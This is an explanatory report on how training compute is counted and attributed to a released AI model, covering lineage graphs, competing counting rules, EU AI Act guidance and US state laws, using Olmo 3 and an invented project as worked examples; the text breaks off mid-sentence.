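# Attributing compute to a released AI model through lineage and checkpoint records

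## What does it mean to tie compute to a released model?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one addition or multiplication is one operation. Regulators use it to pick out models that deserve closer oversight, because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and a developer can calculate it before release. But a released model comes at the end of a long series of computations. Some crashed, some went wrong and had to restart from an earlier point, and some only tested an idea. Tying compute to the model means deciding which computations belong to it, adding up their operations, and keeping records that let an outsider check the total.

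### What training does, and two ways to count it

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts these numbers. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (the forward pass), then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). A program called the optimiser then adjusts every parameter slightly. Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

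The total number of operations is different from the speed of the machine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

One way to estimate the total starts from the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, contains the derivation. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass needs two calculations of about that size for each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for the signal it passes back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP, and the total comes to 6:

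**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

This formula holds for a dense transformer, the standard kind of language model, which uses every parameter to process every token. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published so much about how they built it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model has 32 billion parameters and that its main training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The compute for that phase is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

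The other method starts from the hardware:

**Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that training achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large distributed runs. Olmo 3's main phase took about 9.5 days on 512 NVIDIA H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or 40,704 chip-days. Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that the developers used, and they report a utilisation of about 41%. Multiplying the chip-time by the peak and the utilisation gives 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

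The hardware figure is 35% higher than the other one, mostly because the 41% describes the training code when it is running properly, at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, while the 44.5 days include every crash and slowdown. At full speed, the chips would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time, but the model trained on 5.5 trillion, so about a fifth of the chip time did not go to full-speed training. The rest of the gap probably comes from rounding and from operations that the shortcut formula ignores.

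The result therefore depends on which utilisation figure goes into the formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, gives 21% for steady running but 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. In a later phase that used very long texts, the figure fell to 7.7%. Part of that drop may come from the counting method, because the report's 6-per-parameter rule leaves out the work of relating distant tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. For ordinary lengths the omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the shortcut and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count.

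The two methods often aren't independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by time and peak speed just gives the token-based count again. Comparing the two methods is a useful check only if the chip-hours come from one set of records, such as the cluster's scheduler or a bill, and the tokens come from another.

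### From small experiments to release

Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Developers commonly run two kinds of experiment at this stage. An *ablation* changes one element of the recipe, such as a data source, to measure its effect. A *hyperparameter sweep* is a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The developer keeps the setting that does best.

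The next phase is pre-training, the long main phase on general text. A *run* is one training effort with one configuration. A *job* is one continuous execution on a cluster, as recorded by the scheduler, the software that assigns machines. A crash ends the job, but the run continues in a new job, so a single run of several weeks may appear in the scheduler's records as dozens of jobs.

A training run continues from one job to the next by loading a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, usually with the step number and the state of the optimiser, which keeps running averages of recent adjustments. A checkpoint can also be used to start a new phase of training. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that compares model designs, each long-text training run restores the model and optimiser state from a chosen pre-trained checkpoint, then trains on about 10 billion more tokens.

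A *restart* resumes a run from its last checkpoint after a crash or a stop, and any work done since that checkpoint is lost. In a *rollback*, the developers see that training has gone wrong and choose to return to an earlier checkpoint, discarding later steps that ran to completion and may have saved their own checkpoints. In both cases, the chips performed operations that did not contribute to the final weights, and a formula based on the final token count will leave them out.

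Ettinger and colleagues trained two *branches* from the pre-trained Olmo 3 32B, each on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data, and then merged them by combining their weights into one set. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports the same procedure for a related 7-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the merged Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens that included long documents.

The later phases turned this base model into one that reasons step by step. The team first trained it on worked examples, trying four learning rates in parallel on 256 chips each for 36 hours. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to stability problems. They released the result as Olmo 3 Think 32B. Afterwards they continued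 their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released that as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extension used 4,704 chip-days, about 12% of what pre-training took, and counts only toward the second release, so the compute of "Olmo 3" depends on which set of weights is meant.

### Lineage as a graph

All this is easier to handle as a drawing. Make each checkpoint a point (a node) and each stretch of training an arrow (an edge) from the checkpoint where it began to the one where it ended, and write on each arrow the compute it took. The result is the model's *lineage* graph. To find the compute that went into the released weights, start at the released checkpoint, follow the arrows backwards, and add up every arrow on the way, counting each one once:

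**Ancestor compute = sum of the compute on every edge that lies on some path to the released checkpoint**

For the base model of Olmo 3 32B, using the shortcut formula, the graph looks like this.

| From | To | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Pre-trained checkpoint | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-trained checkpoint | Branch A | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
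| Pre-trained checkpoint | Branch B | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Branches A and B | Merged checkpoint | none | negligible |
| Merged checkpoint | Final base model | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

The sum is 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the full histories of branches A and B would count pre-training twice and almost double the total. For merged models, Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute unique to each branch.

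A run whose weights were carried forward into the release is an *ancestor run*. Every other run is a *side run*, which on the graph either leads to a dead end or has no connection to the released model. The type of run may not show which it is. For example, Ettinger and colleagues list merging among the tasks that followed their four-way learning-rate sweep, and if a developer merges two of the four results, both of those runs are ancestors. Work discarded in a rollback also appears as a dead end. Work lost in a crash never reached a checkpoint, so the graph has nothing for its arrow to point to, and someone has to add it from the job records.

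The graph shows where a model's weights came from, but not what its developers learned from training other models. *ArchSpace* chose a learning rate and batch size on one model design and reused them on a second. Olmo Hybrid took most of its settings from Olmo 3, but no arrow in the graph joins the two models. A full lineage should also record, as a separate kind of link, text that one model writes for another to learn from. Whether the compute behind any of this belongs in a model's total depends on the *counting rule*, which determines what compute to assign to a model and what to leave out.

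### Who needs the figure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and state laws on frontier models use the same number.

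Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because the compute behind the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That seems right if the aim is to tell the biggest models from the rest. Olmo 3's base model is at about a ninth of the EU threshold, so no dispute over counting would change its status. But the method could matter for a model recorded at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because another 12% would put it over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30% either way, but that tolerance is for honest difficulty in estimating and doesn't permit a developer to leave out a run.

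### Three questions for an auditor

When a developer hands over a compute figure and the records behind it, the auditor must check whether the compute was measured correctly, whether it was assigned to the right model, and whether anything is missing from the records.

Measurement is the easiest of these. The auditor can redo the arithmetic, check which utilisation figure was used, and compare the two methods. The comparison has to allow for some difference, because Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models in Epoch AI's data. Assignment requires a lineage graph and a counting rule. People can disagree about the rule, but once they settle on one, the auditor can use it to sort the recorded runs.

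Completeness is much harder to check, because the auditor has nothing to recompute or sort for a run that nobody recorded. Comparing the two estimates won't expose the run either if the developer omits it from both the token count and the chip-hours, since the estimates will agree as well as before. Erben and colleagues concede that such a cross-check cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator still relies on information supplied by the developer.

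If an ancestor run is missing from the records, the lineage graph should show a checkpoint whose starting weights have no recorded source. To find a missing side run, which leaves no such gap, the auditor needs a figure from outside the training records for the total accelerator time the developer had available in the period. The auditor then subtracts the time tied to recorded runs and to other known uses, such as serving customers. The remainder is the *unassigned compute*.

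To get that total, the auditor must know about every cluster the developer owned or rented. Erben and colleagues suggest asking the cloud companies, which already hold billing and performance data. They note that this could fail because a developer might split its work among several providers or belong to the same company as its provider, and because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Even with a complete total, the auditor would learn only how many chip-hours are unaccounted for, not whether the chips were training an unrecorded model, idle or broken during those hours.

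## Which compute counts as the model's own?

There are at least four rules for deciding which compute counts as a model's own. The narrowest counts only the compute whose results remain in the released weights, and the widest counts nearly all the compute the developer used in developing the model. The EU's rule, which depends on what contributed to the model's capabilities, falls between these two, as does a rule that traces cause and effect back to the last significant human decision. Their totals for the same project can differ by a factor of seven.

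### An invented project

Suppose a developer releases a language model with 70 billion parameters after training it on 15 trillion tokens. The developer had abandoned a first attempt after 5 trillion tokens. During the second, it rolled back to earlier checkpoints several times, discarding steps that covered 0.75 trillion tokens in total. It finished by training three branches on 0.5 trillion tokens each, then averaged the weights of two to produce the release and discarded the third.

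Part of the training text was synthetic. The developer used an unreleased model with 400 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens for it. The team had also run ablations and sweeps to choose the training recipe.

Training costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as before. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so it costs 2.

| Work | Tokens | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 15 trillion | 6.3 |
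| Steps discarded in rollbacks | 0.75 trillion | 0.315 |
| Abandoned first attempt | 5 trillion | 2.1 |
| Two branches averaged into the release | 1 trillion | 0.42 |
| Discarded third branch | 0.5 trillion | 0.21 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 trillion | 1.6 |
| Ablations and sweeps | various | 3.0 |
| Training the 400-billion-parameter model | 15 trillion | 36 |

The total is about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The main run alone is 63% of the threshold.

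### Counting only what survives

The narrowest rule comes from *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. On the lineage graph, this means adding up only the ancestor runs. For the invented model, the main run (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and the two averaged branches (0.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP together) total 6.72 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

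The surviving-work rule makes sense if compute is only a stand-in for capability. Suppose two developers release identical models, but one had a month in which half its training went wrong. The rule gives both models the same figure, as a measure of capability should. It is also fairly easy to apply, since the developer needs only the history of the weights it released.

The Forum leaves out recomputation for a similar reason. The backward pass of training uses many intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. To save memory, developers often delete some of these results and calculate them again when needed, which doesn't make the model any better. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP to the usual 6, so the chips do a third more work. In the invented main run, that would be another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the abandoned attempt used. An auditor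 who starts from chip-hours therefore has to find out whether the utilisation figure includes recomputation.

The Forum also accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For the invented model, 5% is 0.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the compute used in all the rolled-back steps. When several variants of one foundation model are above a threshold, the Forum wants developers to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

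The weak point is the word "explicitly". The release contains no weights from the discarded branch, but the team presumably discarded that branch because it did worse than the others, and the comparison improved the release. The ablations may have mattered more than the branches, since they settled which recipe to use for the entire main run, but the surviving-work rule doesn't count their compute.

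The Forum's brief also does not mention synthetic data, so a developer following it would report neither the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to write the synthetic text nor the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the model that wrote it. This is the "distillation loophole" that Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to most strongly in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher or parent. A student can learn a great deal from a strong teacher with little training of its own, and its compute figure will then be small relative to its capability. If the aim is to estimate capability, this is a serious failure by the Forum's own standard.

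### Counting what contributed to capability

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under Recital 111, this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives a general rule from this in the annex to its guidelines. Providers should count any compute that has made the model more capable or will do so later, above all the compute that goes directly into updating its parameters.

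That broad rule applies only when deciding whether a model presents systemic risk. For ordinary general-purpose models, where the threshold is 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider may therefore need two figures for the same model. The invented model's figures would be 6.72 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the lower threshold and something larger for the upper one.

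How much larger the total is depends mainly on the synthetic text. If outsiders can't obtain the data, the provider must include the forward passes used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to get the 10. In the invented project, the large model generated 2 trillion tokens in all, which adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 8.32 × 10²⁴. If the developer had selected those 2 trillion from more than about 4.1 trillion generated tokens, the total would have exceeded 10²⁵.

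The Commission exempts several kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses);
- work that improves capabilities only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research, or synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards;
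- training the parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputation to save memory.

The ablations and sweeps fall under human lessons, and the 400-billion-parameter model's training falls under distillation. The abandoned first attempt also falls under human lessons if the team started again from random weights. The total then stays at about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

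If the team had instead loaded the last checkpoint of the abandoned attempt and trained from there, rather than starting again from random weights, the first attempt's 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count towards the model's total. The Commission requires providers to include the compute behind any weights they merge or inherit, and it names weight initialisation as an example. The total would rise to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold, even though the developer did the same amount of computing in both cases. The difference is a single parent link, which might appear in the records as one line of a configuration file giving the path to a checkpoint.

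The link adds 25% to the figure, less than the 30% error the Commission allows. An honest estimate of 8.3 × 10²⁴ could be acceptable even if the true figure were as high as 1.08 × 10²⁵. Auditors therefore have to check the lineage itself, because they can't infer a hidden parent from the size of the total.

#### Where a model begins

Some duties, such as assessing a model's risks, last for the model's whole lifecycle, so the Commission also had to decide when that lifecycle starts. It chose the start of the "large pre-training run", which a footnote defines as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. Under this definition, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think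 look like two stages of one model.

Under the annex, compute can count toward a model even if it was used before the model's lifecycle began. This includes compute used to generate synthetic text months before pre-training and to train inherited weights, however old. The start of the lifecycle affects when the provider's duties begin. If the main run in the invented example continued from the abandoned attempt, the large pre-training run arguably began with that attempt, and so did the provider's duties. If the main run started from random weights, nothing in the released model derives from the attempt, and the lifecycle began later.

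Providers have to apply all this in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. If the estimate falls short, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected use. Suppose the invented team planned a fresh start, estimated 8.3 × 10²⁴, and decided after a poor first week to go back to the old checkpoint. It would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

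The guidelines are not legally binding. On its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission describes them as its own interpretation of the AI Act, and says they will guide enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In May 2026 the page still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. The regulation that amended the Act in July 2026 postponed rules for high-risk systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), it did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a slip for 2025, since the day and month are the same.

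#### Objections to the contribution rule

The Commission treats ability passed on through weights very differently from ability passed on through text. If the invented developer had cut its 400-billion-parameter model to 70 billion parameters and continued training, the release would inherit the large model's weights and, with them, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the large model wrote training text instead, the release inherits only the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to write it, about 4% as much. It's hard to believe that the two releases would differ nearly that much in capability.

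One defence is that the parent is a separate model, which its own provider will have to report. That works when the parent is on the market. In the invented project it isn't, so its training may not be counted in anyone's figure. The Commission seems to have changed its position on this. Casper and colleagues praised the consultation draft for counting teacher models, but the final text exempts the training of those models.

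One practical reason to exempt public synthetic data is that a developer collecting text from the web can't know which pages a model wrote, let alone how much compute went into each. But the exemption applies no matter who published the data, so the hypothetical developer could apparently post its 2 trillion tokens online and subtract 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its total. With the inherited checkpoint included, the total would fall back from 1.04 × 10²⁵ to 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

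### Following cause and effect

The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a more principled way to draw the line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay in favour of hard limits on AI. He defines a "compute causal graph", which, for any output of a model, contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes the model's training and data preparation. If another model produced some of that data, the graph also includes the computations behind that model, and so on backwards. In doubtful cases, Aguirre would assume that a causal link exists unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise.

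Without a stopping point, the count would include most of the history of computing, since a chip designer's simulations affected the chips, and the chips affected the model. Aguirre therefore cuts the graph wherever a human has made a significant change to the input. If people wrote the training text, the count stops there, even though they typed it on computers. He also adds a teacher model's training compute to that of the model distilled from it, and excludes trials that people discard based on human judgement.

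For the invented model, the causal-history rule adds the writing of the synthetic text and the training of the writer to the surviving work:

**6.72 + 1.6 + 36 = 44.32, or about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

This assumes that people chose which branch to discard, when to roll back and what to learn from the ablations. The rule is therefore stricter than the Commission's on teacher models and roughly as lenient on failed experiments.

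The rule's strength is that it applies however ability passes from one model to another. Weights and text both carry causal influence, so a developer gains nothing by switching between them. This suits Aguirre's proposal to cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and register runs above 10²⁵, because a cap would give developers a strong reason to look for any route the rule left out.

Which compute counts depends almost entirely on the cut, and Aguirre doesn't say what makes a human change significant. If a person writes a one-line prompt and the model writes ten pages in response, the text is surely the model's. If an editor then rewrites half of those pages, the answer is much less clear, and a developer may have billions of documents of both kinds. Public data is also a problem because scraped web pages now include text from other companies' models. Under a strict reading of the definition, each of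 those models would belong in the graph, but the developer has no records of their training. Aguirre presents the graph as a "ground truth" that practical methods would approximate, so he may not expect anyone to trace it completely.

If the 400-billion-parameter model generated text for five releases, each release's total includes all 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train that model. Each total is correct as a history of its release, but adding the five together counts the same chip time five times. An auditor who wants to reconcile the models with the cluster and find the unassigned compute therefore has to count each run once, even if it appears in the causal graphs of several releases.

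### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final AI system. They explicitly include theoretically unnecessary operations that the hardware still performed, such as multiplications by zero, and activities less directly tied to training, such as curating data or training a teacher model. They also reject leaving out recomputation and discarded branches.

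They argue that once a regulation depends on a compute figure, developers have a reason to keep it small, and every exclusion gives them a way to do so. Developers could move work from the final run into a teacher model or describe it as an experiment, but neither would lower the figure if all compute counted.

The invented project used 1.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP excluding the teacher's training and about 5.0 × 10²⁵ including it, both over the EU threshold. On this view, the teacher's training counts toward the total because closing the distillation loophole is one of the rule's main purposes.

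By "upstream", Casper and colleagues must mean something closer to "earlier in the same development effort" than "ancestral to the released weights", the natural meaning on a lineage graph, because the latter would exclude the discarded branch and they object to that exclusion. The hard part is then deciding what belongs to the effort. Suppose the ablations guided both the 70-billion-parameter model and its larger sibling. The developer could assign all 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each model, split it equally, or split it in proportion to their size, and there is no physical basis for preferring one of these methods. Basic research that helps every later model is even harder to assign. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity is inevitable and suggest that regulators might sometimes do better to regulate developers or families of models.

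As a remedy, it proposes an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe what it did and why, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption in a way an auditor can check.

Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. Developers may leave out the compute behind open resources they obtained for free, on the grounds that everyone can access these resources and records of them are often inconsistent. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and treating it as free, regulators could still count anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. The second exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to do less safety work.

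The main objection is that the total stops tracking capability. A careless team that wastes half its chip time gets a higher figure than a careful team with the same model. Careful experimentation also raises the figure, so a developer near the threshold might cut back on ablations that would have made its model more reliable. Such a rule measures effort, or perhaps resources. That can be reasonable to regulate, because a developer able to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a project can probably build other powerful models too. But regulators would then have to raise any threshold that was set for final training runs.

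Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum's member companies would have to do the reporting. Two of the three people who wrote the whole-project proposal hold fellowships funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the third works there. Aguirre runs the institute. These interests help explain why each side is so alert to the other's weak points, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

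### The totals compared

The table gives the invented model's total in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Rule | Fresh start | Main run began from the abandoned attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving work | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Contribution to capability (EU) | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Causal history | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| Whole project | 49.9 | 49.9 |

The unreleased teacher accounts for most of the spread. Without its training compute, the totals for a fresh start would range from 6.7 to 13.9, roughly a factor of two. The choice of rule therefore matters much less for a developer that uses no distillation than it does in the table.

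The parent link does not affect the whole-project total, however, because that total includes the abandoned attempt either way. Narrow rules depend on correct lineage, since one wrong parent link can move a run in or out of the count, while wide rules depend more on a complete list of runs. An auditor should therefore ask for the separate rows of the first table, with the parent of every run, before considering which total is right. Anyone can calculate all four totals from those rows.

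### What American state laws count

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This is close to the surviving-work rule. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, ablations or abandoned runs, and because it lists only what the count must include, whether other compute counts is open to argument.

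The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's own compute cost was over $5 million. Because the student inherits the teacher's legal status under this rule, nobody has to decide how many of the teacher's operations belong to the student. An auditor still has to establish that the distillation took place. New York later amended the act, so the definition now in force may differ.

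According to Casper and colleagues, SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill, similarly set a second threshold for further training of a model that was already covered.

The same paper recommends separate triggers for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one is enough. The main test in the New York bill required both, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either threshold. The invented project would fall outside these laws under any of the four rules, because even its whole-project total is only half of 10²⁶.

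### Rollbacks

Rolled-back steps updated the model's parameters, but the surviving-work rule excludes them, while the whole-project rule includes them. The Commission's text supports both readings. It includes any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" and treats a model as the same model throughout its development, so an update made in March counts even if the team undid it in April. But the general principle is contribution to capabilities, and an update that the team undid contributed nothing to them, except perhaps through what the team learned from it.

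Leaving out the rolled-back steps seems the more natural reading, and the choice rarely matters. In the invented project, counting both the rolled-back steps and the discarded branch would raise the EU figure from 8.3 to 8.8 × 10²⁴. The Commission already expects providers to document their assumptions, so a provider within a few per cent of the threshold would do well to calculate the total both ways and explain its choice.

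The causal-history rule could treat two otherwise identical rollbacks differently, depending on whether a person or a script chose which data to skip. After a rollback, teams may skip the batches of data that seemed to cause the trouble. The discarded steps then affect the final weights, because they determined which data the model never saw again. The rule counts those steps if a script detected the problem, rolled back and skipped the data automatically. It doesn't count them if an engineer looked at the curves and decided what to skip, because it treats human judgement as a break in the causal chain.

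### Several full runs, one winner

Suppose the hypothetical developer had trained the entire 70-billion-parameter model three times with different settings and released the best of the three. The surviving-work rule would assign 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the release's main run, although the developer used 18.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP across all three runs.

The Commission's annex has no example of this. Its treatment of synthetic samples suggests that all three runs should count. If generating 100 samples to keep 10 means counting 100, then training three models to keep one looks like the same thing on a larger scale. But compute is exempt if it contributes only through lessons learnt by humans. This suggests excluding the losing runs, as long as people compared the three and the losing runs showed only that their settings were worse. It's debatable, though, whether picking a winner is a lesson or a step in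 production.

How much the extra runs help also matters. Three attempts give the developer a choice between three models that are probably quite similar. Spending the same 18.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one longer run would normally improve capability more, which is why developers do long runs. Counting the losing runs in full therefore overstates what they added, but ignoring them would let developers train as many candidates as they like without adding to the counted compute. Overstating seems safer for full-scale runs, because they are few, each is easy to find in the cluster's records, and each produces a model the developer could release.

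If the developer merges all three runs by averaging their weights instead of picking one, all three count under every rule, although the amount of computing is the same.

### Experiments that AI agents run and judge

The exemption for "lessons learnt by humans" assumes that a human does the learning, which was safe to assume when researchers designed each ablation, read the results and wrote the next recipe themselves. But Aguirre observed in 2025 that AI was contributing more and more to its own improvement. An AI agent can itself propose a change to the recipe, launch the runs, compare the losses and write the best setting into the main run's configuration.

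If no person takes part, the exemption does not fit. The general rule should then apply, and the experiments plainly contributed to the model's capabilities. For the invented model with a fresh start, counting them adds 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raises the EU total from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.13 × 10²⁵. The model passes the threshold once agents judge about 56% of the experiments, measured by compute. None of these totals include the compute used to run the agents.

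Most real cases will be less clear-cut. An agent might run 200 ablations and recommend a recipe in a one-page summary, which a researcher reads and approves. The researcher has learnt something, but perhaps only which learning rate the agent recommends. If approval alone is enough for the exemption, a developer can keep it by having an employee sign off without reviewing the work. But a rule that approval is never enough would also deny the exemption to ordinary research with automated tools, such as hyperparameter sweeps, which have used automatic scoring for years.

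Aguirre's distinction suggests a workable compromise, which is to check whether the person changed anything. A researcher who rejected some recommendations or redesigned the next round has put human judgement between the experiments and the model, but one who approved all 200 results without reading them has not. To apply this test, an auditor would need the usual training records, the agent's logs, and a record of who approved each decision and what they changed.

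The Commission could address this by changing its list of exemptions, which the annex says may change as technology evolves. The whole-project rule needs no such change because it includes the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of who read the results.

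## How much compute goes to work other than the final run?

In the invented project, the work that survives in the release accounts for about half of all the computing, excluding the teacher model. Researchers have estimated this share for several real developers. Most of their estimates are much lower, from 23% down to less than 4%, though one is two-thirds. Some of this spread reflects real differences between projects, but some comes from the units. The researchers counted dollars, chip-hours or electricity, and none had a FLOP figure for an entire project.

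### Estimates from company accounts

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate how much OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives about $5 billion for R&D.

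The final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025 cost roughly $500 million on the same group's estimate, or 9.6% of the total. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI estimated its cost from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, and the possible costs run from $130 million with every low value to nearly $1.2 billion with every high value.

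The two-year assumption matters less. The final runs would be 12% of R&D compute if OpenAI hadn't spread the research cost at all, and 8% if it had spread the cost over three years. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which provided a firmer total to compare final runs against. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a newsletter article for Epoch AI, compares that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. Because developers pay for a model's training some months before they release it, the article matches each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter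 later. It matches MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar year 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

The cost of each final run is an estimate, converted from FLOP:

**Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For most models, the peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, pre-training utilisation is 15–35%, and the price is $1.50–$3 per GPU-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of values. Their central estimates are 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation range of 5–20%, but their appendix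 gives 1–10%. Using the lower range would at least double the estimated cost of those phases.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its disclosed spending covers only compute rented from other companies, not hardware it owns.

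A company's R&D spending also covers a lot of work unrelated to any particular release, such as basic research, unreleased models and early work on next year's models, so an auditor can't work out one model's development cost from the total.

Nor are shares of money shares of FLOP. Engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that final runs reach twice the utilisation of everything else. OpenAI's 9.6% of spending then becomes

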